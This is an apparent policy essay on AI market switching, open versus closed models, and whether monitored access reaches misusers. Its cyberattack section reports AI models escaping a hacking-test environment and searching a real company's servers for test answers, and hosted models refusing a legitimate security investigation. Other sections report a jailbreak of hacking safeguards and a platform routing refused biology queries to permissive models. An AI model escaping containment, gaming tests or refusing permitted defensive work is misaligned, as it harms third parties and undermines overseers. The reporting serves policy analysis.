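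Customers rarely changed supplier in the year before mid-2025. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports Menlo's survey of more than 150 technical leaders. According to BigDATAwire's summary, only 11% of teams had switched providers, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found in OpenRouter's data that each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet took its users mainly from the previous Sonnet. All of these models were on the same marketplace, so the difficulty of connecting to a new supplier can't have been the only reason users stayed with Sonnet. Programmers seem to have liked how it worked.

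Routers have since made switching easier. A router is software that sends each request to the model that suits it best or costs least. Sacra lists Vercel, Cursor (a coding tool), Databricks (data), Ramp (expense management) and Kong (API management) among the businesses that now offer one. Once a company has tested several models behind a router, it can send more of its work to a cheaper one with little effort. It may keep its main supplier for difficult tasks, so a router can sharply cut that supplier's income without ending the relationship.

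Switching to a cheaper model can save enough to justify the work involved. According to Taboga, Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga also cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than $0.50 with DeepSeek. At those prices, a hypothetical firm whose programmers use such a tool for 20,000 hours a year would save about $190,000 a year by switching. If the move cost $100,000 in staff time, it would pay for itself in a little over six months.

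A customer can also wait for open models to catch up. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed ones. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, an organization that tests which tasks models can complete and measures each task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

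Estimates of the lag vary by method. Nagle and Yue found that open models' average lag behind closed models on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. The closed models' lead looked considerably larger on harder tests introduced in October 2026, so the lag may be longer than four months for the most demanding work.

How much the lag matters depends on the customer's work. A firm that translates product descriptions needs about the same ability every year. Once a closed model can do the job well, the firm has to pay the higher price for only about four months, until an open model can do it too. A firm that gives its agents harder projects whenever a better model appears will always want the newest one. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used the most capable models on average, while translation was done with some of the weakest, at only $0.17 per million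 input tokens. Even in late 2025, at least 90% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models well below the best available. Cheap models can therefore compete for most use, but closed models still have an advantage in the hardest work, which may include some of the most dangerous.

### Switching costs without much of a network effect

Only switching costs and quality keep these customers from leaving. There is little evidence that a company gains much when other companies choose the same model.

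Strong network effects should have kept a leading model in the lead, but on OpenRouter the top model usually held first place for only a few months. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. DeepSeek has led for much of 2026. Suppliers' shares of large companies' API spending also changed quickly. According to Menlo, Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Google may not have lost customers, because the market was growing so fast. If API spending grew 5.4-fold, as companies' total AI spending did, Google's sales more than doubled. But most new money went elsewhere, and strong network effects would have drawn it toward the established suppliers.

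Popularity does have two weaker effects. A provider with many customers can use their corrections and complaints to improve its models, which attracts more customers. Taboga thinks this advantage is real but can't say how long it lasts, because competitors may be able to recover much of it through distillation. A popular open model also attracts more hosts, who then compete on price. In 2025 sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the relationship was weak.

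A funder therefore can't expect early customers to bring in later ones, as they do in Katz and Shapiro's model. The best place to build switching costs is probably the software around the model. Menlo estimates that sales of the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. A company that has built its work around one of these agents has a reason to stay with the lab that makes it, whereas a company that uses Cursor can change models without changing tools.

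## When restrictions on AI services drove users away

Most customers who moved to open models in 2026 seem to have done so for price and quality, and it is hard to tell them apart in market data from customers who left to escape control. A few cases where someone visibly restricted an AI product are more informative, although something else usually changed in the same weeks.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

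OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government blocked it too. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* explains that developers there used OpenAI's API to get around the block. According to a timeline by Caixin Global (2024), some Chinese users reported in April 2023 that OpenAI had banned their ChatGPT accounts. The API still worked for many people more than a year later. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed users in China that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported regions on July 9. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* lists Russia, Iran and Venezuela among the other countries affected.

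Chinese AI companies responded within about a day. They made generous but mostly short-term offers, according to NDTV, Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024) and Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.

| Company | Offer to OpenAI's customers |
|---|---|
| **Baidu** | 50 million free tokens, plus an amount matching their use of OpenAI; free fine-tuning, migration tools and advice; until July 25 |
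| **Zhipu** | 150 million free tokens |
| **Tencent** | 100 million free tokens for new users, until the end of July |
| **Alibaba** | Free tokens and help with migration |
| **01.AI** | A half-price replacement plan |

Human users on OpenRouter have recently averaged 3,500 tokens per request, so 50 million tokens cover about 14,000 requests. That is enough for a small developer to test a new model thoroughly, which a company hoping to keep new customers would want.

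Nobody seems to have published a count of how many developers accepted. They had little choice about leaving OpenAI, so the episode is weak evidence about whether customers leave because of monitoring or refusals. Some would probably have moved anyway, because Alibaba was already selling its Qwen-plus model for much less than GPT-4. The period before the cutoff is better evidence. Developers kept using a service that was not meant for them and might shut them out at any time, presumably because it was better than what they could get at home.

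The Chinese offers were for hosted services, so companies still supervised the developers who accepted them, but these companies answered to Beijing. The switch matters little to a funder who wants an accountable host in charge and doesn't mind which one, but the US government lost whatever oversight it had through OpenAI.

### American chips and Chinese buyers

The US government has also tried to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Selling chips gives a company less control than hosting a model, because Nvidia can't see what customers run on its chips. Nvidia and the US government have power over those customers because they can stop further deliveries.

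Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of its best chips, to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack". About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In August Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that some senior officials had found Lutnick's remark insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

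The US government then offered a much more powerful chip, the H200. It considered export applications from January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports.

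This time, Beijing held up the sales. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China. China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, and that Chinese chips were by then taking over the market.

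Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200 chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, while several big companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. But even a quarter of that stockpile, 150,000 chips, would be more than the 100,000 that all ten approved companies would have received at 10,000 each.

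The Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government refused to let them become dependent. It had good reason to worry, having seen Huawei lose Google's apps and its supply of advanced chips. The shipments it finally allowed in August stopped within three months. A lower price would not have solved this problem, because the companies that would have saved money were not making the decision.

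Lutnick's remark may have made little difference, since China had been building up its own chip industry for years and gained from protecting it. But it illustrates a difficulty with subsidizing AI to keep foreign users dependent. A government usually has to justify such spending in public, where those users and their governments can hear the reasons.

### A refusal during a cyberattack

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model repository, and took several sets of login credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish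 an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. It took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days.

The team had a legitimate job, tried the hosted models first, and left because the models refused the work. Price was not a factor, so a subsidy could not have kept the team. Nothing in the market data comes as close to a pure case of restrictions driving users away.

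But Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to leave. It already had the hardware and engineers, and its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had previously opposed restrictions on such models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Running the model on its own hardware also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face calls this a second benefit, so it probably wasn't the reason for the switch, but it might have led the team to make the same choice on another occasion.

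People drew different lessons from the incident. Delangue told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face wrote in its account that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it advised other defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it. Doing so would also make it easier to leave a hosted service.

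Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work. The models got out of the test environment through an unknown software flaw and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. Safeguards like the ones OpenAI had turned off had stopped the people investigating the attack.

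OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which lets vetted security teams use its models for defensive work. That brought at least part of Hugging Face's security work back to a supervised service. OpenAI had an obvious reason to help the victim of its own test, so this doesn't show how easily other defenders can gain admission. But trusted access is a more promising way to keep such users than a discount, as long as they are approved before an attack. A small company with no approval and no spare hardware would have had no alternative after the refusal.

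### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a larger test because it removed a popular model overnight. The Commerce Department used its export control powers on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Forlini says the government acted after hearing of a *jailbreak*, a way to get past Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

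David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift toward suppliers in their own countries. An unsigned study of OpenRouter's traffic, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), concludes that something like this happened and that Z.ai's GLM models gained most of the traffic Anthropic lost. However, the study's daily figures suggest a different cause.

| Date in June 2026 | What happened | GLM-5.1 and 5.2, billions of tokens per day |
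|---|---|---|
| **2–12** | Fable 5 on sale from June 9 | about 63 |
| **13 (Saturday)** | First full day without Fable 5 | 42 |
| **14 (Sunday)** | – | 36 |
| **15 (Monday)** | – | 50 |
| **16 (Tuesday)** | Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 | 262 |
| **17 (Wednesday)** | Z.ai published its weights | 600 |
| **22–30** | – | about 330 |

After the shutdown, GLM's traffic was still below its usual level on Monday, when people went back to work. It jumped only when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a better model that cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. This suggests that the shutdown alone didn't send customers to GLM, but some may have needed a few days to react, and some who tried GLM-5.2 might have ignored it if Fable 5 had been available. The two events were too close together to separate these effects.

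The study's weekly figures also overstate the change. They show GLM's share rising from zero in early June to 6.7% at the end of the month, but they seem to count only GLM-5.2, which did not exist in early June. The older GLM-5.1 already had nearly 2% of the traffic.

Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 came out to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. The later figure was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before the release. Some of the fall must be tokens that Fable 5 had been handling. Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect and which many of them had been using a few days before.

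The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards on hacking were strong enough. OpenAI's share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 2.9% to 4.5% in the second half of June, so its customers did not visibly leave either. No published figures show that either restriction moved customers to open models, but the available data don't rule it out, especially among foreign companies and governments that sign long contracts and don't buy through OpenRouter.

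Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, criticized the restrictions on other grounds. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball wrote that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. He also doubted that anyone would build $100 billion data centers to serve only the companies that the government allowed. If open models are about four months behind, 18 days is around 15% of the time before an open model matches a new closed one. A closed developer needs the income from that period to pay for its next model and keep its lead.

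### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

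There is no evidence yet that the pause on new releases has moved anyone to open models, and a few days would be too short to see it. Customers may also react less than they did in June, because the pause takes away nothing they already use. The effect should appear later, if open models catch up with Anthropic's current ones while its better models stay inside the company. The pause could also slow the progress of open models, since their developers would have no new Anthropic model to distil.

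Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks careful behavior can attract people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, which its competitors then became interested in. He adds that customers sometimes respond similarly, but his only detailed example is about hiring, and people may care more about principles when choosing an employer than when choosing a supplier.

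### Companies that left before anyone cut them off

Some companies have moved to open models without a restriction forcing them to. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, an article on the quiet spread of Chinese models abroad, describes three American and Canadian businesses that replaced closed US models with open Chinese ones as the basis for their own: Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey, and the information company Thomson Reuters.

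Wang attributes these moves to fear of two "switches". The US government controls one, as the June order showed. The supplier controls the other, and can raise prices, change its terms or start selling a competing product. Harvey had particular reason to worry about competition, because OpenAI, one of its investors, was moving into legal work.

The June order can't explain Cursor's decision, because Cursor released its model, Composer 2, in March. Within a day, developers had found signs that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thomson Reuters' head of technology compared using another company's model to renting a house and training one's own to buying it. That describes a wish to own an asset, which a company could have even if it trusted its supplier completely. Lower prices are a simpler explanation that also fits many of these moves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to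 fight Chinese AI* says that US companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheaper and about as good.

Fear of the supplier probably played some part, and it matters more when the customer is a business like Harvey, which serves more than 2,000 institutions. When Harvey changes models, its clients' work moves too, perhaps without their noticing. But those clients still use a hosted service, so supervision passes from a large AI developer to a smaller company that may be less prepared for it.

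### Customers who accepted restrictions

The published cases exaggerate how often people leave, because departures make news and customers who put up with a refusal rarely write about it. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic sold Fable 5 with strict safeguards on biology and hacking, and kept a version without them, Mythos 5, separate. Customers still adopted Fable 5 quickly, and after four days it was receiving 22 requests on Vercel's service for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8.

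The shutdown did not drive them away from Anthropic's other models either. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of customers' spending at 61% in June, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April. Total spending grew by 27% in June, so spending on Anthropic's models rose by about 19%, even though the newest one was unavailable for more than half the month. Open models' share of tokens grew from 11% in April to 29% in June, mostly because of DeepSeek, but they accounted for less than 4% of spending.

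Anthropic kept at least 72% of spending on coding agents, office agents and app building, where Vercel considers mistakes most serious. These customers could have switched by changing a setting. They seem either to have thought a better model was worth the risk of another interruption, or to have relied on Vercel to find a replacement if service was interrupted again.

Fable 5 returned in July with tighter limits. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that it passed coding and debugging tasks to the older Opus 4.8, that customers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and that they would soon have to pay for it with credits. Developers on the forum Hacker News complained that this was a bait and switch. But Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in October, though more slowly than before, according to Patience. Some of those who complained may have left, but new customers and heavier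 use by existing ones more than made up for any who did.

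## Whether monitored access reaches the users who matter

Most customers kept buying from Anthropic after it restricted its best model, but they are not the main people supervision is meant for. A low price mostly attracts the people who least need watching, which creates a selection problem.

Suppose 100 of a million AI users are planning harm. A subsidy raises the share of ordinary users on monitored services from 60% to 95%, but raises the share of those 100 only from 20% to 25%. The number of unmonitored users falls from about 400,000 to 50,000, while the number of them planning harm falls only from 80 to 75.

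The usual reply is that many offenders use monitored services anyway, because they are careless or need a better model than they could run themselves. Officials defended the Clipper chip in much the same way. AI companies now publish reports on the misuse they find, which allow a partial test of this claim.

### Offenders who used monitored services anyway

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including some run by spies, data thieves, propagandists and weapons engineers. One Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. A Chinese defense researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defenses. The researcher was also running another model on an internal network, where no outsider could monitor it, and presumably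 used Claude because it was better.

The need for a better model doesn't explain every case. Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. The newer of the two came out in October 2025, so if open models are about four months behind, an equally good one was available well before Anthropic discovered the researcher in May 2026. Habit or convenience seems to have mattered more than model quality. Anthropic does not claim the researcher meant harm.

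Some offenders are also careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

A more serious case in the same publication supports both sides. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described running Chinese open models locally. But the editing requests exposed a much larger program with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The posts that OpenAI traced to the campaign had almost no audience.

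In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to analyze. Still, there is no sign in their data that the more dangerous hackers were leaving the service because of the bans.

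### How late the providers noticed

According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds misuse through automatic tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. In several of the 2026 cases, a lot of misuse had happened before Anthropic acted.

| Case | Known activity before Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|
| **Activist hacking European political groups** | A month of work on stolen access keys; got inside at least 14 organizations |
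| **Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group** | About three weeks of attacks using one victim's key |
| **Bird flu researcher** | Thousands of messages over several weeks |
| **Network of fake dating apps** | About 2.4 million messages in two weeks, in conversations with at least 25,000 people |
| **Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic** | Daily broadcasts, until an outside research group tipped Anthropic off |

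The activist and the data thieves used keys that belonged to Anthropic's customers, so the customers paid for the attacks and appeared responsible for them. A subsidy can't undercut access that is already free to the attacker. Checking identities at sign-up doesn't help either, because the real customer has already passed the check.

Attackers use generous offers such as free trials to subsidize their operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one group that tried to use a script to open premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them, and another that pooled many accounts behind a relay. A provider that gives away tokens to attract users therefore has to check who they are, which makes the offer less convenient for legitimate users.

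Some attacks are also too fast for investigators to stop. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details. An investigation weeks later might identify them and help their victims, but only an automatic filter could have stopped the campaign.

### Sensitive requests that go elsewhere

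In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. Some of the scientists were connected to military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American computers, under an arrangement that kept no record of what users wrote.

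Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform regained access within days. Its developers then made it send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. They also wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Meanwhile, the virus researchers kept using Claude to edit their work. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm either.

Selection can happen among a single person's requests as well as among people. If a customer splits requests between models, a subsidy might attract 99% of their tokens to the monitored one but miss the 1% that should be monitored. The routers that companies use to save money could sort requests this way for anyone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which more and more offenders use several models, so each provider sees only part of their activity.

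### Offenders the providers can't see

Every offender Anthropic and OpenAI banned had either chosen a monitored service or stolen access to one. People who run open models on their own machines are discovered only if they mention it to a hosted model, as the Chinese police user did. The companies' evidence shows that monitoring reaches some dangerous people, but not what share of them. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

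One case shows how much a single provider can miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals were planning a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Clues in their code, such as an invented severity score, convinced Google's analysts that an AI model had helped write it, though probably not Google's own Gemini. The analysts have not named the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a hosted model whose provider failed to notice the misuse.

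Official bodies have mostly tested what open models will do rather than recorded what people do with them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have also jointly assessed Kimi K3. These tests show that an offender who switches to such a model will face few refusals, but they don't measure how many offenders have switched.

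The clearest evidence of misuse concerns sexual images of children, because offenders share them where investigators can count them. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make such images and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

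Unlike the spies who used Claude, these offenders gave up little by avoiding supervision, because open image models were already good enough for what they wanted and ran on an ordinary gaming computer. Monitored services probably reach offenders only while open models are clearly worse or more trouble to use for the job at hand. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

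### The distillation accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. These are the best figures on how much abuse a provider can detect and how much can happen before it does. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

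When Anthropic looked at the accounts together, it found that many shared payment methods and sent similar requests at the same times. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But MiniMax's is the only campaign Anthropic says it caught while it was still running. Banning accounts one by one did little, because the resellers who ran them opened new ones. One reseller network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

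Anthropic then improved its detection and shared what it knew with other companies, but the numbers it reported in September were much larger.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | – | Over 151 million | May–July |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May–July |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | – | – |
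| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| **Z.ai** | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| **Xiaomi** | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

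Other providers have the same problem. Google (2026) reported that it had stopped frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further in July, saying that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. But Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks when Kimi K3 came out, so it can hardly have contributed to more than the last stages of training. Most of the Moonshot requests that Anthropic describes went to the older Opus models.

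Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's strong safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

Distillation should be one of the easier kinds of abuse to notice, because it takes so many requests. Someone planning an attack might need only a few dozen, too few to stand out by volume, so the provider would have to recognize the danger from what the person wrote.

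### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that companies that sell API access may be the *least-cost avoiders*, a term in law and economics for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They see new accounts, payments, disguised connections and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. Stout also worries that if a government restricted open models but tolerated weak API security, it would protect AI companies from competitors that their own carelessness had helped to create, which would give those companies less reason to be careful.

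This argument works well for distillation, since anyone who wants a closed model's answers has to get them through its API or from someone who did. It works less well for stolen keys, because the customer who left a key in public code could have prevented the theft more easily than Anthropic could detect it.

When someone runs a downloaded model, no API owner can block what they do with it. Stout still opposes banning open models, partly because defenders need them. A $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, but a free model running on each device might check messages for fraud at little cost.

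### What hosts of open models could do

Third-party hosts of open models own APIs too, so Stout's argument should also apply to them. They could check identities, keep logs and filter requests, which would cover everyone who rents an open model because running it themselves is too expensive or too much trouble. Logging is clearly practical, since Anthropic found that some resellers of Claude already save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data.

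The big cloud companies currently promise little about the open models they host. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested any Chinese model, and that model was DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to assess the risks. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model. They may still monitor their customers for abuse, which doesn't require having tested the model.

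A host of a model like the DeepSeek one that CAISI tested can't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, so it needs its own filters. Filters cost money and sometimes block honest customers, as Hugging Face discovered when it investigated its break-in. Hosts of the same open model compete mostly on price and speed, so if only one of them adds filters, some of its customers, including those it most needs to watch, will probably switch to the others.

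Identity checks are also weakened because many requests reach a host through a router or reseller, so the host may know which company sent a request but not which person wrote it. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that tools for combining several accounts can hide individual users' behavior from safety monitoring. The router or reseller would also have to check identities, or give the host enough information to do so.

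Licenses might give developers some influence over hosts. Kimi K3's license requires a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. A developer could use an agreement like this to require logging and filters. This requirement would be easier to enforce than a rule for everyone who downloads the model, because large hosts are few and have reputations and assets to lose. But there is no indication that Moonshot uses its agreements this way, and customers might never see the terms.

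Even if every host kept good logs, a user could rent a bare machine from a cloud company and install an open model on it. The cloud company would know who was paying but would not normally see the prompts. Checks on hosts would therefore work best against people who lack the skill or patience to set up a model themselves.

### The defenders' head start

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that supervision matters less if defenders can prepare before dangerous abilities reach everyone. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are safe, people can use them during those months to learn what the next open models will be able to do and prepare for it.

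Some evidence suggests that companies can keep their strongest models from people who would misuse them, at least for a while. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved Fable or Mythos. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. Guru and colleagues add that Anthropic studies its most capable model's hacking abilities before releasing it widely. Anthropic also lets approved defenders do work that its filters would otherwise block.

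Defenders also have to be able to use the lead. Suppose they take a month to find a serious software flaw and two months to fix it, and most users take another two months to install the fix. Defenders then need a lead of at least five months. Distillation could shorten the lead they have. Defenders who have no access to the strongest model, or whose requests it refuses, gain nothing from its lead.

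Giving defenders a head start conflicts with making supervised AI cheap for everybody. The head start lasts only while other people can't use the same abilities, so a provider has to withhold its best model or restrict what most customers can do with it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it doesn't sell to the general public. A subsidy could still make older models cheap, but subsidising a new model from its first day would let attackers start at the same time as defenders.

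Preparation is also much harder in biology than in software. A company can send a security update to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can develop, test and distribute a new vaccine that quickly. Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening than hacking, but expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so that a small attack would frighten governments into banning open models before a large one became possible. Alexander admits that there may be no small attack in time to serve as a warning, because such attacks are rare and AI improves fast. A ban also wouldn't remove the models people had already downloaded, including the one the attacker used.

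## Government subsidies for controllable AI, and the arguments over them

The closest thing to a public subsidy for controllable AI is a US program that helps companies sell AI abroad. But the government created it to compete with China, and it promotes both services that a provider can monitor and chips that customers could run themselves. Chinese developers are competing by offering models that anyone can download for free.

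### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI, from chips to finished applications. *Promoting the Stack*, a guide from the AI policy institute IAPS, explains that the Commerce Department had 90 days to set up a program in which groups of companies could apply for government loans, diplomatic help and other support. The guide's example is OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly building a data center abroad and selling access to models there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that foreign governments often struggled to choose among so many American products, while Chinese companies sold ready-made packages. The program works a little like a default, because a buyer who doesn't want to compare products can take the whole package.

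The Commerce Department was supposed to ask for proposals for the American AI Exports Program by October 2025 but did so only on April 1, 2026, after a rollout that Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) called delayed and sometimes confused. According to the department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), each package had to include hardware, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures and applications. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, lists further conditions: at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, Americans should own and control the model's developer, and no package may include open-weight models from China or other "countries of concern".

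The department received 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A Commerce official said this was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former officials said they had expected far more, according to a Politico report cited by GPPi. Officials also worried that they had too few staff to promote so many products abroad.

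On November 16, the department named the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen packages will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. A further phase, due to open on November 30, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package. It is too early to know how many customers the program will win.

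By November the government was calling it the American SI Exports Program. An executive order of September 29, 2026, had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal language. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a government agency that finances purchases of American exports, had launched its part of the program as ExportAI in May and renamed it ExportSI, citing the order on its ExportSI page. Despite the new name, ordinary servers, cooling equipment and software still qualify for the loans.

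### What the loans are worth

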